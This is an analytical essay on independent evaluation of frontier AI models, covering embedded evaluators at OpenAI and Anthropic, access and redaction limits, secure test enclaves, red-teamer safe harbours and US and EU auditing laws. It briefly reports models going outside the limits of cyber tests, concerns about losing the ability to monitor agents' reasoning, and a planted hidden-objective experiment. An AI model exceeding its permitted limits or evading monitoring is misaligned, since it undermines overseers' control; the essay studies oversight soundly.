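The two arrangements differ most in how they treat employees' remarks. Suppose an engineer at OpenAI tells someone from Apollo that a monitoring system missed two weeks of activity in September. According to NPR, if the engineer isn't on the approved list, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish the remark unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way, such as by finding a gap in the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

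There is a reasonable case for part of this, since a casual remark may be wrong and a company shouldn't have to respond publicly to every rumour among its staff. Requiring a second source would deal with that. But when the company also decides who may talk freely, it learns which employees have something to report. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. They therefore have few ways to find out whom to ask for.

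Anthropic tells its staff to treat METR's team much like colleagues who work on alignment risk, and it can't block METR's publications. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company's condition that METR must not reveal redacted information when it criticises a redaction. Readers might learn, for instance, that Anthropic removed a paragraph about training that METR considered important, but not what the paragraph contained. METR's report will also describe its access and other limits, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

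METR takes no fee from either company, but Goodfire looks more like a supplier. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to debug and improve models. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but the possibility of another offer gives Goodfire a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

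### The evaluators' minimum conditions

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) on 18 September, before either arrangement began. It lists five conditions for credible embedded evaluation, and neither company clearly meets all five.

The evaluator must be independent, with full editorial control and no other significant business with the company. METR comes close to meeting this standard at Anthropic, although Anthropic chose it and Gyges objects that METR's staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. SecureBio doesn't have editorial control as long as it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture appears to fall short of the standard because it has other business with Anthropic.

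Companies should also embed several organisations with different expertise. OpenAI does better on this, with four evaluators in the top tier compared with Anthropic's one. Anthropic says it is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

The signatories want evaluators to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and to speak directly to the company's board. They would permit redactions only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Both companies' stated reasons for redactions fall broadly within that list. However, intellectual property can be interpreted broadly, and Transluce has accepted a much wider restriction that prevents it from publishing anything about internal models.

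Evaluators also need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. METR's donors reduce the financial risk, but Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has at the company.

The final condition is access equal to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders. Anthropic also withholds its models' architecture, which this exception doesn't cover. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. OpenAI's approved lists and selected records provide much less access than this condition requires.

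The pilots OpenAI has agreed to so far also fall well short of the continuing, employee-like access Altman pledged. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. That is plausible for a first phase, and four working pilots may be more useful than a broader promise that nobody carries out. OpenAI's explanation would be easier to believe if the company published a date by which an evaluator would have the access Altman described.

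Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, signed the forum's letter in a personal capacity two months before Transluce agreed to OpenAI's terms. The two decisions may be consistent, since an evaluator that insists on every condition may get no access, and by accepting less it can at least report what it sees. But if each evaluator negotiates alone, a company can give the next contract to whoever asks for least. Evaluators would have a stronger bargaining position if they shared a contract and refused to weaken it. The forum's AEF-1 standard, which some evaluators already use, contains a draft of the necessary terms.

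### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job", in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. Korbak believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking intellectual property.

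OpenAI, by contrast, said that an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said it had uncovered a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their public letter, but did not say what this was. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company's research leaders denied that the three were dismissed for raising safety concerns and promised to keep working with outside assessors.

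Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the evidence. Both could be partly true, since a researcher can sincerely raise a safety concern and also break a rule about confidential documents. Whichever account is right, an engineer who knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after working with an evaluator, but not exactly what they did wrong, may decide to say nothing. Balesni also recalled that, in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised.

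OpenAI could list in a written rule the categories of information that staff must not share with evaluators, and promise not to punish anyone for sharing the rest in good faith. Evaluators could then ask questions without putting employees' jobs at risk, and the company would still have a clear basis for dismissing someone who passed on its customers' data.

### Why companies set limits

Companies restrict access partly for security. A thief who copied the weights of an advanced model could run it without any safeguards. Hackers could also target evaluators. In August, METR (2026) described how an attacker found one of its systems exposed on the internet after a fault silently disabled the login. The attacker stole a key to METR's account with access to public models and used it for three weeks. A similar breach involving an unreleased model could have been much worse.

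METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, restricts details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, and has them use code names (METR, 2026). These rules do more to prevent careless disclosure in conversation than to stop a skilled attack.

Versions with fewer safeguards create a different danger, because the model itself may do damage during a test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside partners had identified incidents in which models went outside the limits of cyber tests. Some of these tests deliberately use lowered safeguards. Companies therefore have good reason to require secure test sites before they provide such a version, although OpenAI's own containment also failed in July.

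Customer data is the easiest exception to justify. A hospital that sends patients' records to an AI company hasn't agreed to let an evaluator read them, and someone investigating how a model behaves can usually work with anonymous or invented records.

Trade secrets are a harder problem because an evaluator may need to know how a company trained a model to judge why it misbehaves, and competitors would want the same information. Anthropic withholds architecture details partly because its evaluators may also work for other companies. It also uses binding confidentiality agreements, and METR's embedded team can't share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Reuters, as carried by CNA, reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Since a company benefits from defining trade secrets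 broadly, someone else should be able to check disputed redactions. A retired judge with a technical adviser could read the redacted text and decide whether it contained a trade secret.

Security is a better reason for some of these limits than for others. If evaluators work in the company's offices on its computers, sensitive files never need to leave, which is a reason to require company hardware, as Anthropic does. Security is a weaker reason to stop evaluators from talking to engineers who already know the secrets.

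### Testing a model without taking it away

A secure evaluation environment lets an evaluator run tests on a model without receiving a copy. In a simple version, the developer keeps the model on its own machines. The evaluator sends a test program, which runs on those machines and can read the model's activations, and only agreed results, such as scores, are sent back. The developer may be able to see the test questions, which is a problem if the evaluator wants to use them again.

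A stronger version uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip that even the computer's owner can't read. The developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the test, both encrypted. The chip decrypts them only inside the enclave and signs a statement of which program it ran. If both sides have approved that program, neither has to show the other what it sent. An evaluator could use DualChem's questions this way without revealing them to the developer.

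Limits on output can protect a model's weights well. Suppose a model has a trillion one-byte weights. If at most 100 megabytes can leave the environment each day, a thief would need 10,000 days, or about 27 years, to copy them all, while 100 megabytes is plenty for reporting scores. The same limit gives little protection to a training method that an engineer could describe on one page, so someone still has to check what a program is allowed to report.

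Using an enclave could also slow exploratory testing, because an evaluator often needs to see one result before deciding what to look for next, and approving each new program could take days. The chip's signature proves only that a particular file was tested. To show that customers get the same model, the developer would need to publish a cryptographic hash of the weights and use similar hardware to prove which file its public service runs. Embedded work also includes interviewing engineers, which can't be done through an enclave, so this method can replace only some of that work.

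The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety, describes a gap between what such techniques make possible and what evaluators use. One likely reason is that the developer would pay much of the cost of setting up an environment, while evaluators and the public would get much of the benefit. The software could be a public good like Inspect. A government or charity could pay for one well-tested version, and regulators or insurers could then ask developers to install it.

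### Researchers without a contract

Most academics, journalists and small evaluators will never work inside an AI company such as Anthropic. They test what they can through ordinary accounts, or apply to programmes in which companies have given researchers free credit. These programmes help people who can't afford thousands of queries, but the company chooses whom to admit and can reject critics. The credit doesn't usually come with access to the model's weights, its training records or a version that doesn't refuse requests.

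The terms of an ordinary account can also prevent testing. OpenAI's terms, for example, have prohibited customers from bypassing its safeguards, which is what red-teamers try to do. A company may suspend a researcher's account, and the researcher may worry about a lawsuit even if the company would probably never bring one. In late 2023 the artist Reid Southen published images from the image generator Midjourney that closely resembled scenes from well-known films, and Midjourney closed his account.

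In 2024, Longpre and other researchers responded to such problems by proposing a safe harbour for people who test AI systems in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. A developer would promise not to sue these testers. It would also promise not to close their accounts for such work, or at least to give them an independent appeal. Universities or non-profits could decide who qualifies, to keep companies from choosing only friendly researchers.

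One objection is that an attacker could claim to be a researcher. An automated monitor can't distinguish between them if both try 500 ways to get instructions for a nerve agent. Advance registration with a university would help, but a journalist may need to test without warning, because a company that recognises her account could treat it differently. Protection after the event would be more useful to her. To qualify, she would have to show that she had followed the rules, kept dangerous answers private and told the company before publishing. The company could still block her account during an apparent attack, as long as it restored the account promptly once she had explained.

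A company's promise can't bind prosecutors or other companies, so part of a safe harbour would have to be set in law. In the United States, researchers worry about laws against computer hacking and against bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research on generative AI from the law on technical locks. It concluded that the problems researchers described came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms. That conclusion supports addressing account suspensions and contract terms directly.

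A safe harbour would cost little and would let many more people check claims about public products, but not claims about internal models or training runs. The signatories of the forum's letter therefore ask for broader access for independent researchers as well as embedded evaluators. Secure environments could provide some of this access, for example by letting a university team run an approved interpretability test without joining the company.

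### Why access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make evaluation results useful now that companies have promised to give evaluators access. An evaluator with full access can still use a poor test. OpenAI notes in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that many earlier evaluators treated models like chatbots and just asked them questions. Doing that with an agent would reveal little about what it does over several hours with access to a company's computers.

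Sometimes reviewers with access mainly learn how little evidence there is. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had a section on the danger that AI could automate AI research, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used a model. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. Because of problems with the survey's sample size and the detail and framing of its questions, METR thought it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Access to more of the same survey wouldn't have fixed this. METR also did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave certain non-public evidence out of the report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

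A clean report should reassure people more if the evaluators were more likely to find any fault that existed. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a serious hidden fault. A clean report lowers that chance to about 15 per cent if the evaluators would find such a fault 30 per cent of the time, and to about 2 per cent if they would find it 90 per cent of the time. In either case, the evaluators could truthfully report that they had employee-like access and found nothing.

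Evaluators could estimate their detection rate by repeating Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment on a larger scale. An outside referee could plant 20 different faults in test copies of a model and its records, then give evaluators the same time and access they have in a real assessment. Finding six would roughly support using the 30 per cent figure. That figure would probably still be too high, because faults that people know how to plant may be easier to find than those nobody has thought of.

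## Who sets the standards and licenses the evaluators

Even with full access to a model, an evaluator has to decide what counts as safe enough, and readers of its report have to judge whether the evaluator was competent. In established industries, different bodies do these jobs. Suppose a city wants to ban unfair hiring models. A standards committee defines fairness and how to measure it, a licensing office checks that evaluators are competent and independent, an evaluator tests each model, and the city bans those that fail. If any of the four does its job badly, the ban won't work. For example, an honest evaluator using a poor definition of fairness will approve unfair models, and models that fail a good evaluation will stay in use if the city ignores the report.

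### How the US government approves encryption

The United States has divided the work in this way for encryption since 1995. A cryptographic module is the hardware or software in a product that encrypts its data. NIST and a Canadian agency run a programme that checks modules against a standard called FIPS 140:

1. NIST issues the standard. The current version, FIPS 140-3, takes most of its requirements from an ISO/IEC standard.
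2. NIST's accreditation office inspects private laboratories and accredits those with suitable staff, equipment and procedures.
3. A manufacturer chooses an accredited laboratory and pays it to test a module. The laboratory compares the module's output with known correct answers, examines its design and, at higher security levels, checks how well it resists physical tampering.
4. The laboratory sends its report to government reviewers, who can question it before they approve the module.
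5. NIST publishes a certificate, which normally stays active for five years.
6. Federal agencies buy products containing approved modules, because they must use them to protect sensitive unclassified data. NIST treats data encrypted by any other module as unprotected.

The last step funds the others by giving companies a reason to hire a laboratory. A company that wants to sell secure phones to the Treasury, for example, needs a certificate even if it thinks the test is a waste of money.

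Manufacturers choose and pay the laboratories, as factories in Gujarat did with their pollution auditors. But manufacturers gain less from choosing a lenient laboratory here, because government reviewers read every report and NIST can withdraw the laboratory's accreditation. In testing, laboratories found security flaws in nearly half of the 164 modules NIST surveyed from the programme's early years.

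The reviews that keep laboratories honest also cause long delays. If laboratories submit 300 reports a year and reviewers can finish 250, the queue grows by 50 a year, and after five years a new report waits a year for review. Manufacturers have recently waited more than a year, and NIST acknowledges that validation can take longer than developing the product. In response, it has issued interim certificates that last two years and is trying to automate more of the process.

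A certificate also covers only the version the laboratory tested. If a manufacturer fixes a security hole, the fixed module needs approval again, although NIST has a quicker route for small changes. In the meantime, an agency may have to choose between an approved module with a known hole and a fixed one without a certificate. Because AI models change often, a similar scheme for AI would need a way to approve updates in days.

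Careful testing also can't make up for a bad standard. In 2006 NIST approved a method of generating random numbers for use in encryption. The following year, two Microsoft researchers showed that its designers could have built in a secret way to predict the numbers. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 suggested that the NSA had done so, and NIST withdrew the method in 2014. Until then, an honest laboratory could find that a product followed the standard exactly, and so help certify encryption that the NSA could probably break.

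### Regulatory markets

FIPS 140 is slow partly because public officials approve detailed rules and check every report. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, would give more of this work to private companies. In her "regulatory markets", the government sets a required outcome, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. AI developers must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. Each regulator writes its own rules and checks its clients, and the government can withdraw a regulator's licence if its clients don't meet the required outcome.

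The usual argument for this, as AI Frontiers summarises it, is that officials understand advanced AI less well than its developers and rules fixed in advance soon go out of date. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, has proposed a version that he compares to bank supervision. Fathom has turned it into model legislation, which calls the private bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs).

Competition between private regulators could make testing cheaper without making anyone less safe. If one regulator runs 30,000 trials to find a certain kind of failure, and a competitor invents a method that finds the same failures in 5,000, developers will switch to the cheaper regulator. Under a public standard that specified 30,000 trials, they would have to wait for a committee to change the number. But developers would be just as keen to switch to a regulator that ran 5,000 trials and missed most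 of the failures. The government can reward the effective regulator and punish the ineffective one only if it can tell them apart.

In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, unlike in Hadfield's version, developers opt in to verification. In return, they receive a signal that customers trust and more certainty about their legal position. Fathom wants verification to be compulsory only for catastrophic risks. It also describes the builder, the tester and the standard-setter as three separate bodies. The government does set the overall goal, but an IVO that designs its own methods writes much of the standard it applies.

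### The American laws

American legislators have adopted parts of this model in different combinations. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and the other four measures in the table are law.

| | Who licenses evaluators | Who chooses the evaluator | What the evaluator checks | Legal benefit for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A new Under Secretary of Commerce | The developer, which must hire one | Whether safeguards against catastrophe are adequate | No shield from lawsuits in the sponsors' summary |
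| Connecticut's pilot | The consumer-protection department, for up to five IVOs | The company, if it opts in | Whether a product meets the state's safety outcomes | Certification helps in court but is not a full shield |
| California's SB 813 | The Government Operations Agency, for IVOs | The company, if it wants an audit | The risks of an AI system | A court can take the audit into account |
| California's AB 1405 | The same agency, which must register all auditors of controls needed under state law | The company, if it wants an audit | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | None of its own |
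| Illinois's SB 315 | Apparently nobody | The developer, which must hire one | Compliance with the statute | The developer meets its legal duty |

The entry for Illinois is partly an inference from Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, which calls California the first state to regulate who may audit AI. This implies that Illinois leaves developers to judge an auditor's competence.

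Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it is now chapter 179 of the state's laws for that year, according to the official record reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). AI Frontiers wrote that the bill failed in 2026, but it was describing an early version, most of which was dropped. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), that version would have had the Attorney General appoint private certifiers to three-year terms and given developers an advantage in court if their models were certified. A later version would have created a state commission to write safety standards, but the legislature dropped that too.

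California's final law has the Government Operations Agency set criteria for IVOs and designate auditors who meet them. The law doesn't create a safety certificate for models or require anyone to hire an IVO. An IVO can accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result, but it may still hope that a favorable result will help renew its contract.

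Anyone who audits the controls that state law requires of a company will have to join a public register by 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The legislature weakened one of the independence rules before passing the bill. An earlier version banned auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, but the final law bans them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor who plans to apply soon afterward has a reason to be lenient.

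An executive order that Newsom signed on 18 September requires the agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months before the law's deadline. Mondaq gives both May and December 2027 as the order's deadline for the register. Newsom also used the order to ask for expert advice by 16 November 2026 on placing IVOs inside AI companies and on a "kill switch" for advanced models, so California may go further than its present laws.

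### What the FRONTIER Act would check

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires two kinds of outside checks on AI developers. Those that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, and earned more than $50 million, must pay an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own published safety framework. Those that have spent at least $10 billion, and earned more than $5 billion, must also hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The second check matters more because a company can fully comply with a framework that is too weak.

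An applicant for an IVO licence sends the Under Secretary a plan listing its proposed benchmarks and methods. Once it has a licence and a client, it can ask for unredacted records and interview staff. It must report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes before officials see the findings. The IVO must also describe any limits on its access. If it believes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who can suspend the model, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). As under FIPS 140, the evaluator doesn't decide what to do about the dangers it finds.

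However, the bill's definition of "good enough" leaves the IVO a lot of discretion. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion of benefits and might cause a disaster costing $500 billion. An IVO that puts the chance of disaster at 2 per cent would expect $10 billion of harm and approve the safeguards, while one that puts it at 5 per cent would expect $25 billion and reject them. Nobody can currently estimate such chances well enough to prove either IVO wrong, and the developer chooses which one to hire.

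The bill also contains little about the official who would oversee all this. The LessWrong article *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes this criticism. The bill establishes the Under Secretary's post in its list of definitions, and the sponsors' summary doesn't mention a budget or staff for the office. The new official would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing IVOs. NIST has a queue of more than a year for reviewing encryption modules, which are much simpler than a company's plan for preventing catastrophes.

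The FRONTIER Act may change considerably before a vote. In September it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Democrats then won both chambers of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan, the Democratic sponsor, was revising the bill and might proceed without Obernolte.

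Trahan's revision could determine whether the state laws survive. The July version would stop states from imposing new auditing and verification duties on developers for catastrophic risk, and its sponsors named the Illinois law as one of its targets. The revised version would reportedly override only weaker state laws. States could then keep trying different schemes, although a developer might have to satisfy several auditors at once.

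### Whether competition rewards leniency

Evidence from other industries suggests that certifiers tend to become more lenient when they compete for business from those they judge. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied about 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private testing stations in New York State. Most drivers wanted a pass rather than an accurate measurement, and those whose cars failed were less likely to return. Stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars.

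Becker and Milbourn found something similar in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011). Companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate how likely they are to repay. As Fitch, a third agency, gained market share, the two established agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting defaults. Neither study was a randomised experiment, but both reached the same conclusion about very different businesses.

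Competition between evaluators does less damage when they all test against the same detailed standard. American workplace regulators recognise about 20 laboratories that compete with Underwriters Laboratories to certify electrical equipment. A manufacturer can look for the cheapest or quickest one, but each must apply a published product standard, so a rival or an inspector can buy the product and repeat the test. It would be much harder to show that an IVO had been too lenient in judging whether a company's "governance policies" are adequate.

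The threat of losing a licence is supposed to keep IVOs strict. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if the models it verified fail to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation, unless the IVO had warned about the problem and the developer ignored its advice. Fathom praised the bill for letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field".

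Catastrophes are too rare to reveal much about an IVO's work. If a careful IVO has three clients, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of a disaster every year, it has a 93 per cent chance of seeing no disasters in five years. A lenient IVO whose three clients each have a 2 per cent annual chance of a disaster still has a 74 per cent chance of seeing none. A regulator that waits for disasters will probably find no difference between the two. It would learn more from near misses and from repeating some of each IVO's tests.

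The exception for IVOs that gave a warning rewards candour, but it could also reward long lists of warnings. An IVO could protect its licence by recommending 200 changes every six months, knowing that no developer will make them all. Requiring IVOs to rank their recommendations, and to say which ones the developer must carry out before release, would make this tactic less useful.

Congress could also make it harder for developers to dismiss a strict IVO by applying the rule that listed American companies follow when they change financial auditors. A company must announce the change within four business days and disclose recent disagreements with the auditor, who can publicly dispute the company's account. The FRONTIER Act asks the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on whether IVOs are independent of the industry. Those reports would be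 more informative if the office could see which developers had replaced their IVOs, and why.

With these rules, and repeat tests by public staff, competition could plausibly improve methods without rewarding the most lenient IVO. If developers only have to choose a licensed IVO, the results are more likely to resemble those of emissions tests and credit ratings. Fathom accepts that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than compulsory verification. The FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for the largest developers, so it would be safer for an outside body to assign their IVOs than to let them choose.

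### Protection from lawsuits

Legislators can license evaluators without protecting developers from lawsuits, and the two policies need separate arguments. A licence helps the public find competent evaluators. Legal protection gives developers a reason to hire them, but it may disadvantage people harmed by the developers' products.

An early version of California's SB 813 offered developers a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care. If a certified model injured someone, the court would assume that the developer had been careful unless the victim proved otherwise. Suppose victims would win 60 per cent of such cases without the presumption and 20 per cent with it. The share of harm that goes uncompensated would then double, from 40 to 80 per cent, and certification would have to prevent half of all accidents just to leave victims no worse off financially. Strict certifiers might achieve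 that, but the presumption would also encourage developers to look for lenient ones.

The final law gives developers much less. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified by the state is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, this may allow courts to treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but the exact meaning is unclear. An audit could also help the victim. An auditor registered under AB 1405 has to list any deficiencies and how to fix them, and the victim's lawyer could use that list as evidence if the company read it and did nothing. Some companies may therefore avoid audits, which is a drawback of making them voluntary.

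Evaluators may also want protection from liability. A small non-profit might refuse to assess an advanced model if one mistake could expose it to a billion-dollar claim. The June draft of the federal bill would have given IVOs a liability shield, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. But a complete shield would remove one of the few penalties for careless work. Capping an IVO's liability at several times its fee, with no cap for dishonesty, would keep the penalty without making the work impossible to insure.

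### What happened in New York City

New York City's 2021 law on hiring tools shows that an audit law achieves little if its scope is too narrow. Employers who use certain automated tools to choose staff must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. If it selects 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 28 divided by 40, or 0.7. The employer must publish this number, but the law doesn't set a minimum. An employer whose tool scores 0.3 can publish the result and keep using the tool, though it may face a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law.

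The audit doesn't need to cover age or disability, or test whether the tool picks people who do the job well. The retailer's model that rejected parents with gaps in their employment could pass if it rejected fathers and mothers at the same rate. In that sense, the law requires verification of a few statistics but not validation that the tool serves employers or applicants.

The law also lets many employers decide that it doesn't apply to them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence. An employer can say that a manager considered the score along with several equally important factors. Outsiders can't easily challenge that claim because they can't see how the manager reached a decision.

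*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of the law. Its 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the remaining employers had broken the law, because some may not have used a tool the law covers and others may have decided that theirs wasn't one.

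Enforcement was weak as well. The city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints, but applicants who never learn that a tool rejected them don't know to complain. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's own staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

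New York's experience is a warning for California, where the new laws also let companies decide whether an audit takes place. As of July 2026, California had passed no law requiring an independent AI audit, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The state could therefore have a register of excellent auditors but very few audits. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem by defining the companies it covers by computing power, revenue and spending, which officials can check. Its weakness is the vague test that the IVO applies to those companies.

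### Who writes the technical standards

Laws often leave the technical details to standards bodies, whose members are mostly volunteers. ISO and IEC jointly run the main international committee on AI. Each country takes part through its national standards body and has one vote, so in principle Norway counts for as much as the United States. The national bodies also nominate the experts who write the drafts. These experts often work for technology companies or consultancies, which pay for their time.

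Taking part in standards-setting is expensive. An expert who works on a standard one day a week for three years spends about 150 days on it, which at €600 a day costs €90,000 before travel. A large developer may find this a good investment, because it gains from a standard that suits its existing products. A charity for disabled job applicants might have to give up an employee to take part in a single standard, while the developer sends people to several committees and several countries' delegations.

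The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as hiring models, to be accurate, secure and open to human oversight, but describes these duties in general terms. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards that specify the details. Once the European Commission has accepted a standard and published a reference to it, a company that follows it can presume that it meets the corresponding part of the law. For most high-risk systems the company does its own assessment, so no outside evaluator checks whether the standard was strict enough.

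Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, found in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that more than half of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies, and about 9 per cent represented civil society. This doesn't show that companies wrote weak standards, and a committee without engineers would write bad ones. But deciding how many qualified women a hiring model may wrongly reject is a political choice as well as a technical one, and the people who bear the consequences have few representatives on the committee. The EU pays some groups that represent consumers and workers to take part, but they can't vote.

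The June version of California's SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to write standards, with one seat for a representative of workers, one for civil society and two for businesses that make or use AI. The final law drops the commission and requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. The agency consults labour, consumer and civil society groups only "as appropriate". The experts will probably know more about models but are less likely to know what happens to someone a hiring model wrongly rejects.

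Reaching agreement also takes a long time. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the AI Act's standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In October 2025 they agreed to use small drafting groups for the most delayed standards and to let some drafts skip the final vote. This should save months, but the national bodies lose their last chance to object to the drafts that skip the vote. The Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready, and the EU has since agreed to a delay. Companies that wanted the rules postponed therefore had little reason to hurry the committee.

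Governments that wait for a perfect standard lose the chance to learn from using an earlier, flawed version. A public body could instead publish a basic test quickly, label it provisional, and replace it after a year. NIST can do this more easily than ISO because it doesn't need the agreement of dozens of countries, though the episode with the random number generator shows why outsiders should be able to examine its drafts.

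### Paying to read the rules

Many finished standards are not free. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI within an organisation, costs roughly 200 Swiss francs. An auditor who needs ten related standards could easily spend 2,000 francs before starting work. A large consultancy won't notice the expense, but a student who wants to check whether a company meets a standard might give up. Even the American standard FIPS 140-3 relies on ISO/IEC documents that readers have to buy, whereas the previous version was free to read.

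Standards bodies say that sales help pay for their staff, meetings and translation. But charging for a standard makes it a club good when it could be a public good. Suppose 2,500 people buy a standard at €200, and another 10,000 would read it only if it were free. The publisher earns €500,000, and the 10,000 go without, although letting them download it would cost almost nothing. A government could pay the €500,000 and publish the standard for everyone. Most experts who write standards receive none of the sales income, so the subsidy would not have to cover their time.

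Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety. The Commission refused because of copyright, and a lower court agreed. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice overruled them both. It held that the standards were part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public had an overriding interest in reading them.

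The ruling made it much easier to request such standards from the Commission, but it didn't abolish copyright in them or require every standards body to publish its work online. It concerned harmonised standards, so it doesn't necessarily cover a purely voluntary ISO standard. ISO and IEC later went to court to challenge the Commission's release of standards based on theirs. The principle still applies well to AI. For example, a rejected job applicant should be able to read a standard that a company can use to show that its hiring model is lawful.

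### Private certifiers or a public regulator

Leading AI companies now accept outside evaluation in principle but disagree about how much power it should carry. In June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in an essay that the government should regulate advanced models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified third parties would test the models, and the government could block any that failed. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would license evaluators, help fund them from a common pool and stop developers from seeking out lenient ones. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for such a law.

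On Fathom's reading, OpenAI's proposals would leave developers with more control. Developers would hire their own auditors, CAISSI would set the auditing method but not the required level of safety, and the government could only advise on whether to release a model. Fathom prefers that the government set the required outcomes, because even an excellent method may not define an acceptable result. Fathom has an interest in this debate as the sponsor of SB 813, but its distinction between methods and outcomes is useful. The New York law, for example, had a detailed method but no required result.

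Other businesses oppose even modest rules. Several technology trade associations opposed SB 813. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because auditors have no agreed standards, and warned that a register would "breed distrust". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported similar complaints about "aggressive" auditing in the federal draft. The Chamber is right that customers can't use a register to identify good auditors if nobody has defined good auditing. But a register can record misconduct and conflicts of interest from the start, and standards could take years to develop.

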